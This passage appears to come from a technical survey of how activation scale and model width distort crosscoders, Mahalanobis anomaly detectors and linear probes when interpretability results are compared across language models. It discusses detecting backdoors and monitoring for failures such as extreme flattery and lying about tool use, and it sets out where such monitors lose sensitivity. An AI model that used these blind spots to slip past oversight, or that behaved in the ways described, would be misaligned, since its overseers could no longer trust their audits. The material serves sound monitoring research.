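Overall scale distorts both steps. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues found that activation scale differed by up to about 20 times between GPT-J and Llama. If A's activations are 20 times as large as B's, A's errors count 400 times as much in training, and a perfectly shared feature gets $R_i = 20/21$, or 0.95, so it looks specific to A. Scale also affects which features are active, because trained crosscoders compare feature activations with a fixed threshold. This is why Yu and colleagues rescale each student checkpoint to the original student's mean norm before reading its features.

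Equal scales don't remove every bias toward large signals. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) note that rare, small differences between a model and its fine-tuned version contribute little to the total error, so the few active features mostly represent what the models share. One alternative is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference. The subtraction cancels any massive activation that fine-tuning left unchanged. In Kumar's test on a small model with a planted backdoor, the best feature of such an autoencoder scored 0.40 at isolating the backdoor, the maximum the scoring rule allowed, while the best crosscoder feature scored at most 0.01 at the same layer. The test doesn't show whether massive activations caused the gap. Subtraction also requires matching coordinates, which separately trained models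 lack.

### What scaling by the median norm fixes

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. For each model, they multiplied all activations by one constant so that the median norm became $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the widths of the two models being compared. For two models of width 4,096, that is 64.

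Dividing by the median norm instead of the root mean square matters when only one model has extreme tokens. In the earlier example of 99 tokens with a norm of 10 and one with a norm of 1,000, the root mean square is 100.5, and dividing by it shrinks ordinary tokens to a length of about 0.1. In a second model without the extreme token, ordinary tokens would have a length of 1, so their errors would count 100 times as much in a squared-error loss. Dividing by the median gives ordinary tokens a length of 1 in both models.

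However, the extreme token still dominates the total squared length, so Jiralerspong and Bricken also excluded vectors from the training loss if their norm was more than twice the batch median. This mattered most for Qwen, where some norms reached ten times the median, especially at the first token.

Other recent projects handle scale differently:

- *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains a relative of the sparse autoencoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, drops tokens whose norm exceeds 20 times the batch mean. These were almost all first tokens. Extreme tokens raise the mean, so if they made up 5% of a batch, none could exceed the limit.
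- *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses one mean and one standard deviation per layer, which equalizes the scale of layers but leaves the first-component share as it was.
- *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) standardizes each coordinate and then whitens, which does change that share.

As with standardization, researchers need to drop extreme tokens before they compute the mean. On Qwen-2.5-7B's ordinary tokens, the standard autoencoder failed to explain 1.4% of the total variance but 27.8% of the variance outside the first component, probably because Delisle and Tan measured variance from a mean that still included the extreme tokens. The gap nearly disappeared in their Qwen Scope test, where they filtered the data before computing the mean.

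An autoencoder trained without extreme tokens is also unreliable on them. Delisle and Tan trained one on Qwen activations with those tokens filtered out, then tested it on all tokens. Outside the first component, its error was 253 times the variance of the activations.

For Llama and Qwen3, scaling and dropping the extreme tokens together probably remove most of the distortion, since without those tokens the first component accounts for only about 3% of the variance in their base versions. The crosscoder's reported 81.7% of variance explained should then be close to its score outside the first component, if that figure excludes the same tokens. The same score could be misleading for a model with a dominant direction on ordinary tokens. If that direction accounted for half the variance and the crosscoder reconstructed it perfectly, 36.6% of the remaining variance would be unexplained.

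The features still varied between training runs. A Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs with the same settings, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two.

### Removing the component from a crosscoder

Delisle and Tan tested whether normalization is enough. They trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, with three seeds each. Every version subtracted the mean and divided by the root mean square of the norms. One version used a common scale for the two outputs, and another gave each output its own. The table shows what fraction of the 50 most important features recurred in another run.

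| Pair of activation sets | Common scale | Separate scales | First components removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of layer 12 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 91.3% | 3.3% |
| Same, first component doubled in one copy | 3.7% | 2.0% | 83.0% | 1.3% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 93.0% | 3.3% |
| Layer 12 during and after training | 2.7% | 2.0% | 93.0% | 1.3% |

Removing the first components also lowered the unexplained variance outside them, for example from 36.6% to 27.5% for the identical copies. Scaling can't do this because it leaves the first component's share of the variance unchanged. The ranking also contributed to the low figures because it measured importance by the rise in squared reconstruction error, which favors features that build the largest component.

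A crosscoder can pass a common check, showing no differences between two identical copies of a model, and still rank features in an order that another seed would not reproduce. Kassem and colleagues trained their modified crosscoder on two copies of a Llama model and found $R_i$ between 0.492 and 0.506 for all the features reserved for differences, so none was specific to one copy. Delisle and Tan also found no model-specific features with identical copies, but 97% of the most important features were specific to one training run.

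The number of model-specific features also depends on the training objective. For layers 12 and 16, a weak penalty on the summed lengths of each feature's two directions made 28% of the features specific to one layer. A penalty ten times as strong made about 1% specific, and TopK made none.

This test doesn't show whether the method of Jiralerspong and Bricken works, because it left out median scaling and the removal of extreme tokens. All four pairs also came from one model and used the same tokens, so large activations mostly coincided in the two inputs. Two separately trained models can have large activations on different tokens, or only one model may have them. The crosscoder would then need two dominant components instead of one.

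## Can anomaly scores be compared between models in an audit?

An anomaly score of 62 can be lower than almost all scores on ordinary inputs in one model and higher than almost all of them in another. An auditor can therefore learn little from a raw score without comparing it to the same model's scores on ordinary inputs.

To compute anomaly scores, an auditor runs a model on trusted inputs, where its behavior is known to be acceptable, and records the activations at one or more layers. New inputs whose activations lie far from the trusted ones get a high score, and the auditor examines them more closely. This requires no examples of bad behavior, so it might catch problems that nobody anticipated. In a related audit, the auditor runs a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same inputs and looks at how the activations changed. The results of both audits depend on how the auditor measures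 distance between activations.

### Loud and quiet directions

Suppose trusted activations have two uncorrelated, normally distributed coordinates, each with a mean of zero. The first has a standard deviation of 100, and the second has a standard deviation of 1.

An input at (150, 0) lies 150 from the mean, but about 13% of trusted inputs lie at least that far out. An input at (0, 10) is ten standard deviations out on the low-variance coordinate, which should almost never happen. Yet its raw distance is only 10, so a raw-distance threshold low enough to flag it would also flag about 92% of trusted inputs.

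Mahalanobis distance fixes this by measuring each departure in units of the trusted data's spread. The first input then scores 1.5 and the second scores 10.

### What the full Mahalanobis distance ignores

For trusted activations with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance of an activation vector $x$ is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Now replace every activation vector $x$ with $Ax + b$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. The mean becomes $A\mu + b$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, so the squared distance is

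$$(x-\mu)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A\,(x-\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The matrix $A$ cancels, so rotating or rescaling the residual stream doesn't change the score. Stretching individual coordinates doesn't change it either, although comparing equivalent versions of a transformer doesn't require that extra invariance.

A related score does depend on the scale of the activations. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) uses the negative log-likelihood of an activation vector under a normal distribution. This equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank inputs identically within one model and layer. But the constant includes half the log-determinant of the covariance matrix. Multiplying all activations by ten and refitting the distribution therefore adds $d \ln 10$ to every score, or about 9,431 for a width of 4,096.

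The Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary input depends on the model's width $d$. Averaged over the trusted data,

$$E[D^2] = E\big[\text{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\big)\big] = \text{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d$$

A typical score is therefore about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and 59.9 for a width of 3,584. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.7 in both models. A shared threshold of 62 would flag 99.8% of trusted inputs in the wider model and 0.1% in the narrower one.

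Real activations have heavier tails, so their scores spread out more. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports typical distances of 50 to 100 for six Qwen and Gemma models, for which $\sqrt{d}$ ranges from 39 to 72.

### Approximations weaken the protection

Researchers often simplify the covariance matrix because the full one is hard to estimate. A *diagonal* version keeps only the variance of each coordinate. A *truncated* version keeps only the largest principal components. A *regularized* version raises the small variances, either by adding a constant or by moving all variances toward their average (shrinkage). *TrajGuard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), combines truncation with shrinkage.

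The table applies these versions to the two inputs from the example.

| Score | Quiet departure, (0, 10) | Loud change, (150, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 10 | 150 |
| Full Mahalanobis distance | 10 | 1.5 |
| Diagonal | 10 | 1.5 |
| Diagonal, activations rotated by 45 degrees | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| Truncated to the first component | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 added to each variance | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 added to each variance, activations scaled up tenfold | 9.95 | 1.5 |
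| Variances moved 10% toward their average | 0.45 | 1.5 |

The diagonal version, like standardization, depends on the choice of coordinates. After the rotation, it ranks the two inputs in the same order as raw distance. Its average square on trusted data is still $d$, so checking that average wouldn't reveal the problem.

Adding a fixed constant makes the score depend on the arbitrary scale of the residual stream. Truncation and shrinkage toward the average variance avoid this and are unaffected by rotations, so equivalent versions of one model get the same scores. Both methods can still distort comparisons between different models. A massive activation in the trusted data raises the average variance, so the same 10% shrinkage hides more departures in low-variance directions than it would in a model without massive activations.

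### When trusted inputs are scarce

The covariance of $n$ activation vectors has at most $n-1$ directions with nonzero variance. With 1,000 trusted inputs and a width of 4,096, at least 3,097 directions have an estimated variance of zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. One remedy is to compute the distance only within the directions that vary. The score then ignores any departure in the other directions, where an unfamiliar input might stand out most.

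This remedy also makes the trusted inputs useless for setting a threshold. If their vectors are linearly independent and the covariance divides by $n$, every one of them has exactly the same squared distance:

$$D^2(x_i) = n - 1$$

Having more inputs than coordinates doesn't fully solve the problem. For normally distributed activations, the expected squared distance of a new trusted input is approximately

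$$E[D^2_{\text{new}}] \approx d \cdot \frac{n}{n-d}$$

For a width of 4,096, a typical new input scores about 91 if the auditor estimated the covariance from 8,192 inputs, and about 65 if the auditor estimated it from 100,000. Two audits of the same model can therefore produce very different scores for ordinary inputs, so the auditor should set the threshold using trusted inputs that were not used to estimate the mean and covariance.

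### Models trained to behave differently by context

Testing such detectors requires models with known anomalies. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and follow a faulty rule when it mentions "Bob". The detector combined the outputs of probes at all layers and computed their Mahalanobis distance from the outputs on Alice's easy questions. It then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

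Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose extended this work in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (April 2025). They suspected that the earlier detectors had partly learned to recognize the name Alice, so they used 16 names for each character and tested on names missing from the trusted data. Detection got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and scored detectors by AUROC. This is the probability that a random Bob question gets a higher anomaly score than a random Alice question, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC uses only the order of scores within one model, so neither width nor overall scale can create a difference in AUROC between models.

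The detectors combined three kinds of input with two scoring rules. The inputs were activations, estimates of how much each attention head affects the answer (attribution), and estimates of how much changes inside the model could mislead a probe. The scoring rules were Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted points around an input with the density around its neighbors.

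| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe, Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

Every detector did worse on Llama than on Mistral, and the ranking changed. Mahalanobis distance on activations came last of the six on Mistral but second on Llama, so a detector chosen on one model may be a poor choice for another.

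The gap between the two models comes entirely from the five non-arithmetic tasks. On those, the detectors averaged 0.69 on Mistral and 0.50 on Llama, where they did no better than guessing. On the five arithmetic tasks, they averaged 0.90 on Mistral and 0.92 on Llama.

Part of the reason is that Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on some tasks, so there was nothing to detect. Johnston and colleagues list these tasks as science questions, hemispheres and language inference in one place, but list only the first two elsewhere. They say they excluded such cases, yet their results by task include Llama's scores on all three.

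The city populations task is more informative, because Llama did learn the behavior there. The average AUROC was still only 0.49 for Llama, compared with 0.91 for Mistral. But the task had a severe flaw, since the share of questions with the answer "true" differed drastically between the easy and hard sets. On the sentiment task, detection was near chance on average in both models.

The detectors also seem to respond to the context more than to the faulty answer. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.79 where they differ.

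Even with a high AUROC, a threshold set on the trusted data could flag many of Alice's correct answers. The trusted data contained only easy questions, while both test groups were hard, and hard questions may get high anomaly scores just because they are hard.

### Scores that track vector length

Mahalanobis distance corrects for the spread of the whole dataset but not for differences in length between individual activation vectors. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that in some image classifiers, images with long vectors got high anomaly scores and images with short ones got low scores, whether or not the images were unusual. In one model, the detector failed on 10 of 17 sets of artificial images, such as plain black ones, which tend to produce short vectors.

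They scaled every vector to length 1 before estimating the means and covariance. This changes the scores because it divides each vector by its own length, which no single matrix $A$ can do. They then set thresholds that flagged 5% of ordinary images and tested 44 models. On average, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, though three models did not improve.

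Scaling can also make models look more alike. The detector missed 41.6% of unfamiliar images with one SwinV2 model and 21.0% with a large vision transformer. After scaling, it missed 26.7% and 23.9%, so most of the apparent difference between the two models came from vector length.

All this evidence comes from vision models. Scaling may help less with language models if the auditor records only the last token, where norms tend to vary by just a few percent. Norms vary far more across all tokens, but tokens with massive activations need separate treatment even after scaling.

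### Standardizing the changes between layers

A 2026 method avoids choosing a single layer. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look at how the last prompt token's activation vector changes from each layer to the next:

$$\delta_l = x^{l+1} - x^l$$

For each layer, they compute a diagonal Mahalanobis distance of this change from the changes on 200 clean examples. Because layers differ in scale, they subtract each layer's average score and divide by its standard deviation. They then combine the standardized layer scores into one Mahalanobis distance, with shrinkage. Two hundred examples are enough to estimate a full covariance across 28 to 48 layers, but not across thousands of coordinates.

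Taking differences between two layers cancels any massive activation that stays constant between them, but not one that appears or disappears. The diagonal step also makes the score depend on the choice of coordinates.

The layers that reveal an anomaly vary between models. Min and colleagues tested backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The most revealing layer was most often in the middle third of Llama-3-8B but in the last third of Gemma-2-9B and two Qwen2.5 models. Comparing models at the same relative depth could therefore favor some of them.

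Each model had its own threshold, set to flag 10% of clean inputs. In the backdoor tests, the actual rates were 12.5% for Llama, 14.8% for Gemma, and 15.2% and 15.7% for the Qwen models. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but chance alone should also have put some rates below 10%. Their procedure may also raise the rates. They leave out one example at a time when setting the threshold, but apparently only in the last step, so each example still influences the coordinate means and deviations used to score it. That would make the calibration scores slightly too low.

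They also found that thresholds derived from general instructions don't carry over to email or programming tasks, so each threshold is specific to a kind of input as well as to a model.

### Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

A fine-tuned model usually keeps the coordinates of its base model, so an auditor can subtract one model's activation vector from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* for 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its base on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five token positions.

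They then translated these average differences into words. One method inserts the difference into a prompt and records which tokens the model predicts. Another adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model generates text. Both often produced words or text related to the fine-tuning data. An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the two versions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. An agent that could only send prompts did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

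A language model chose how strongly to scale the differences in each case, and the outputs were words that a grader could judge in the same way for every model. The method did not compare the raw size of differences between models.

A start token in the first position has the same activation vector in all 10,000 texts because no other token comes before it. Averaging the difference there adds nothing, and the result reflects only the change in the weights. Minder and colleagues included start tokens in their analysis. In one model, the difference at the start token produced many programming words that inflated the relevance score, and they left that model out of their main results for words.

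Averaging each position separately keeps massive activations at one position from obscuring differences at the others. If fine-tuning changes a first-token value of 1,000 by 2%, the difference is 20. Averaged over five positions, that still contributes 4, which would obscure meaningful differences of length 1 at the other four.

To compare how far two fine-tuned versions have moved from the same base model, one could measure the average difference $\bar\delta$ in units of the base model's spread:

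$$\sqrt{\bar\delta^\top\,\Sigma_{\text{base}}^{-1}\,\bar\delta}$$

In the two-coordinate example, a shift of 10 counts as 0.1 in the loud direction and 10 in the quiet one. The formula fails at a start token because the variance there is zero.

A weak trace doesn't mean that fine-tuning changed little. Broad training for chat left few or no readable traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B and much less so in the Qwen and Gemma models.

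### Percentiles and detection rates

An auditor can compare anomaly scores between models by converting each raw score to its position among the same model's scores on trusted inputs. This position is computed on trusted inputs set aside for the purpose, in the same way as the p-value in null calibration, but with trusted scores in place of shuffled ones. A value of 0.01 means that about 1% of trusted inputs would score at least as high, whatever the model's width or scale. Estimating such a small fraction takes many inputs. With 200 trusted inputs, a threshold at the second-highest score has an expected false-alarm rate of 1%, but the actual rate could easily be between 0.2% and 2.4%. The auditor must also use the same trusted texts for both models and should treat extreme tokens the same way in each.

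Feng and colleagues set their thresholds this way, so that 1% of 2,160 safe conversations triggered false alarms. They trained classifiers to recognize unsafe conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure absent from the training data, such as extreme flattery and lying about tool use. They then added a weighted Mahalanobis distance to the classifiers' scores. The table shows the average share of these unfamiliar failures that each monitor caught. The study's own averages are higher because they also include a familiar kind of failure.

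| Model | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.1% |

These rates are comparable because every monitor had the same false-alarm rate on the same conversations. The distance helped in all six models, but the gain ranged from 3.0 to 8.6 percentage points.

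The improvement from using the distance depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. For Gemma 2 9B, the distance raised the study's average detection rate by 1.2 percentage points at a 0.5% false-alarm rate and by 12.2 points at 2%. Comparing one model at 1% with another at 2% could therefore reverse their ranking.

A false-alarm rate also holds only for inputs like the trusted ones. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combined monitor for Gemma 2 9B flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data used to compute the distance cut this to 7.6%, and the monitor still detected the English failures about as well as before. But those examples also raise the trusted variance in directions that Swahili texts share, which could make the monitor miss unsafe conversations in Swahili. The benchmark contains none, so it can't show whether this happened.

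Detectors with equal false-alarm rates can still differ in sensitivity. Suppose an input is ten standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in all others, which adds about 100 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. With normally distributed activations and a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector using this distance would catch about three quarters of such inputs in a model of width 512, but only a tenth in a model of width 4,096. Fewer flags in the wider model would therefore not show that it is safer. An auditor has to plant known anomalies in both models to measure how much each detector misses.

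## When can probe results be compared across models?

Probe results are comparable across models only if the models' widths, the choice of layer and the penalty on large probe weights don't favor one model. Multiplying a model's activations by 20 can change a probe's accuracy considerably, even though the model's predictions stay the same. The usual cause is this penalty, which researchers add when they train probes.

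### Scale and the penalty

A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from an activation vector $x$ and predicts that a property is present if the score is high enough. Suppose someone replaces every vector $x$ with $Ax + a$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. A probe with weights $w' = A^{-\top}w$ and bias $b' = b - w' \cdot a$ then gives exactly the old scores:

$$w' \cdot (Ax + a) + b' = w \cdot x + b$$

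After any such change, a probe can still produce every set of scores it could before, so a probe trained only to minimize its prediction loss reaches the same accuracy. This holds even if the change stretches a single coordinate a thousandfold.

The argument assumes that the training data determine one best probe. With fewer examples than coordinates, many probes usually fit the training labels perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a logistic probe then tends, as its penalty approaches zero, toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Stretching a coordinate can change which direction this is.

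Most probes also have an explicit penalty. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a common form, which minimizes the average prediction loss plus $\alpha\|w\|^2$. If all activations grow by a factor of $c$, the probe needs weights only $1/c$ as large to produce the same scores, and the penalty on them is

$$\alpha\left\|\frac{w}{c}\right\|^2 = \frac{\alpha}{c^2}\,\|w\|^2$$

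Scaling the activations by $c$ has the same effect as dividing the penalty $\alpha$ by $c^2$. GPT-J and Llama have norms that differ by up to 20 times, so the same $\alpha$ would be effectively up to 400 times weaker in GPT-J.

The same thing happens between layers. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) follows the common practice of setting $C = 1$ at every layer, where $C$ is the inverse of the penalty's strength. Without standardization, a fixed $C$ means a weaker penalty in deeper layers, because activation norms usually grow with depth.

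A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a property shifts two uncorrelated, normally distributed coordinates. It shifts the first by 10, but that coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 within each class. It shifts the second by only 3, with a standard deviation of 1. The second coordinate is thus the better guide. Sadeghi and Becker study probes of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

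where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $\lambda$ acts as the penalty. In the example, these probes have the following AUROCs (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect):

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 0.80 |
| $\lambda = 100$, activations scaled up 20-fold | 0.99 |
| Difference of means | 0.78 |
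| Difference of means, coordinates standardized | 0.98 |

The weaker effective penalty helps here because the example assumes the means and covariance are known exactly. With little training data, it could hurt by letting the probe fit noise.

The gap can be far larger than 400-fold. Sadeghi and Becker compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at about 44% of their depth. The average within-class variance per coordinate, which they call $\tau$, was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. A setting of $\lambda = 1$ would therefore equal $100\tau$ in Llama but less than $0.001\tau$ in Gemma, so they expressed $\lambda$ in multiples of each model's own $\tau$. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment used $\lambda$ between $0.3\tau$ and $3\tau$ in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98.

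Dividing by an average variance corrects only the overall scale. A few high-variance coordinates can inflate the average and make a penalty of $\tau$ too strong for the others. That might be why Gemma's best values of $\tau$ were somewhat lower than Llama's.

### Probes without a penalty

A difference-of-means probe uses $\Delta\mu$ as its weights and has no penalty to set. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations leaves its ranking of examples unchanged, but stretching a single coordinate changes the ranking. A high-variance coordinate can also dominate $\Delta\mu$ even if it separates the classes poorly.

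In Gemma, the difference of means detected truthfulness with an AUROC of only 0.596, while the best penalized probe reached 0.968. Someone who used only the first method might conclude that Gemma hardly represents truthfulness. Although the difference of means detected truthfulness poorly, adding it to Gemma's activations still shifted the model toward true answers.

Early stopping works like a penalty even if the training objective contains none. Consider a least-squares probe on one centered coordinate with variance $\sigma^2$, which starts with a weight of zero and learns by gradient descent with step size $\eta$. After $t$ steps it has learned this fraction of its final weight:

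$$1 - (1 - \eta\sigma^2)^t$$

Training probes for a fixed number of steps can favor the model with larger activations, because its probe learns faster. After 100 steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 and an activation variance of 1, a probe has learned 10% of what it eventually will. If the activations are 20 times as large, the variance is 400 and the probe has learned almost everything by then. In general, making activations $c$ times as large speeds up learning by a factor of roughly $c^2$. Adam's rescaled updates reduce the speedup to roughly $c$ but don't remove it.

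### Width

A wider model gives the probe more weights to fit. With 2,000 training examples, a probe on 4,096 coordinates can generally fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, while a probe on 512 coordinates can almost never fit random labels perfectly. Training accuracy is therefore useless for comparing these models, and overfitting can affect their held-out accuracy differently.

Width also changes what a fixed penalty means, even after standardization. Suppose $m$ standardized coordinates all contain the same signal and the probe needs a total weight of 1. It can give each coordinate a weight of $1/m$, so the penalty is proportional to

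$$m \cdot \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{m}$$

A probe's L2 penalty for reading a signal repeated across 4,096 coordinates is an eighth of what it would be across 512. One remedy is to reduce both models' activations to the same number of principal components, but this can discard a low-variance direction that contains the property. Tuning the penalty separately for each model avoids that loss.

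### Raw or normalized activations

Transformer blocks normalize their input, so a probe on the raw residual stream receives slightly different activations than the next block does. *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, August 2026) measures how much this matters for syntax. It uses structural probes, which map words into a 64-dimensional space where the distance between two words should match the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The score is the fraction of links that the probe recovers.

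In GPT-2, the best score was 0.7755 on the raw stream and 0.7741 after LayerNorm. Across all measured points, normalization lowered the score by an average of 0.005. The difference exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where norms grow sharply.

The structure of LayerNorm explains why the gap is so small. The probe uses differences between word vectors, so the learned bias cancels. Its matrix can also absorb the learned gains and the subtraction of the mean. That leaves the division by each token's own standard deviation, which no fixed linear map can reproduce. If tokens in a layer have similar norms, this division is nearly the same for all of them, so it matters little whether the probe uses raw or normalized activations. This is consistent with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that scaling vectors to length 1 hardly affected their probes.

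This result doesn't settle comparisons between models. Vigneaux and colleagues trained all their probes with Adam, using the same initial learning rate and at most 40 passes through the data. BERT-base, whose stream is normalized after every block, beat the much larger GPT-J by three percentage points. The GPT-2 check suggests that normalization alone would not produce a gap that large. But GPT-J is also more than five times as wide as BERT-base, and its raw norms are much larger than those in the earlier Llama comparison, so unequal probe training could still contribute to the gap.

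### Accuracy and the length of a direction

The length of a probe's direction doesn't measure the probe's accuracy. If activations grow by a factor of $c$, a difference of means becomes $c$ times as long and the weights of an unpenalized probe shrink to $1/c$ of their length, even though the model separates the classes just as well as before.

Scale can affect such lengths even within one model. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (November 2026) computed an "assistant axis" for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. This is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average when it plays other characters. The axis tended to be longer in languages with more text on the web (correlation 0.904).

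The residual stream's average norm also tended to be larger in those languages, ranging from 123.2 for Greek to 183.8 for Chinese. Dividing each axis by its language's average norm lowered the correlation to 0.820. In a regression that included both factors, the coefficient for web share fell from 0.815 to 0.581 but remained significant, so scale explains only part of the trend.

The lesson applies even more strongly to comparisons between models. All 31 languages pass through the same weights, and their average norms differ by at most a factor of 1.5. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, typical norms were about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so comparing the raw lengths of their concept directions would mostly measure differences in scale.

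Dividing by the average norm still doesn't measure how well a direction separates two classes. In the two-coordinate example, dividing both shifts by the same norm leaves the shift of 10 larger than the shift of 3, even though the second coordinate separates the classes better. Dividing each shift by the spread within the classes gives 1 and 3, which ranks the coordinates correctly.

### Moving activations and probes between models

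If differences in scale were the main obstacle to using one model's activations in another, rescaling them should make them usable. Zhang and Xin (2026) tested this in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M's activations to Pythia-410M's, then inserted the translated vectors into the larger model while it answered questions that require several reasoning steps.

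The translated vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the real activations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, but their average norm was 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the receiving model's own. The norms differed because Zhang and Xin trained the map on target vectors scaled to length 1.

| Activations in the receiving model | Answers containing the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.84% |
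| Its own, reinserted | 8.84% |
| Translated | 0.25% |
| Translated, norm corrected | 0.76% |
| Random vectors with the correct norm | 0% |

On 396 questions, correcting the translated vectors' norm raised the average number of correct answers from about one to three, compared with 35 for the unchanged model. Reinserting the model's own activations did no harm, so the insertion procedure did not cause the problem. The remaining problem is in the directions of the translated vectors. Vectors that share a large offset can have a cosine of 0.97 despite such errors. The result shows that matching scales is not enough, although the low baseline and the single pair of models limit how far it generalizes.

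Moving a probe is easier, because it only has to read a property and doesn't have to support the rest of the computation. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their three models on neutral text. If $M$ maps model B's activations to model A's, then $x_A \approx Mx_B + m$ for some constant vector $m$, and A's probe gives

$$w \cdot x_A \approx (M^\top w) \cdot x_B + w \cdot m$$

The translated probe is $M^\top w$. A steering direction, however, is added to the activations, so translating it requires the map from A to B. The two rules give the same result for a pure rotation but not for a map that stretches directions. In Gemma, translating probes with the steering rule reduced their performance to near chance.

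With the correct rule, transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. That figure overstates how well the probes transferred, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. The probes kept 65 to 79% of the target probe's class separation, measured as the distance between the classes in units of their spread.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) transfers probes without fitting a map. It describes each input by the angles between its activation vector and those of several hundred shared reference inputs, which gives every model the same number of coordinates and removes the overall scale of its activations. Transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on average. AUROC fell from 96.2% to 95.9% on two-choice MMLU questions, but from 89.1% to 72.5% on TruthfulQA.

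A model can represent a property even if a probe trained on another model fails to detect it. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes for correct answers scored 0.44 to 0.48 when moved between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, which is no better than guessing, although probes trained on each model worked on that model. A fair comparison of how accessible a property is in different models should therefore use a new probe trained on each one.

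### Setting up a fair comparison

After dropping extreme tokens, researchers should standardize each model's activations using that model's means and standard deviations on the probe's training data only. Including test data would leak information, and using another model's statistics would bring back the scale problem. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) recomputes the means and standard deviations for every training split.

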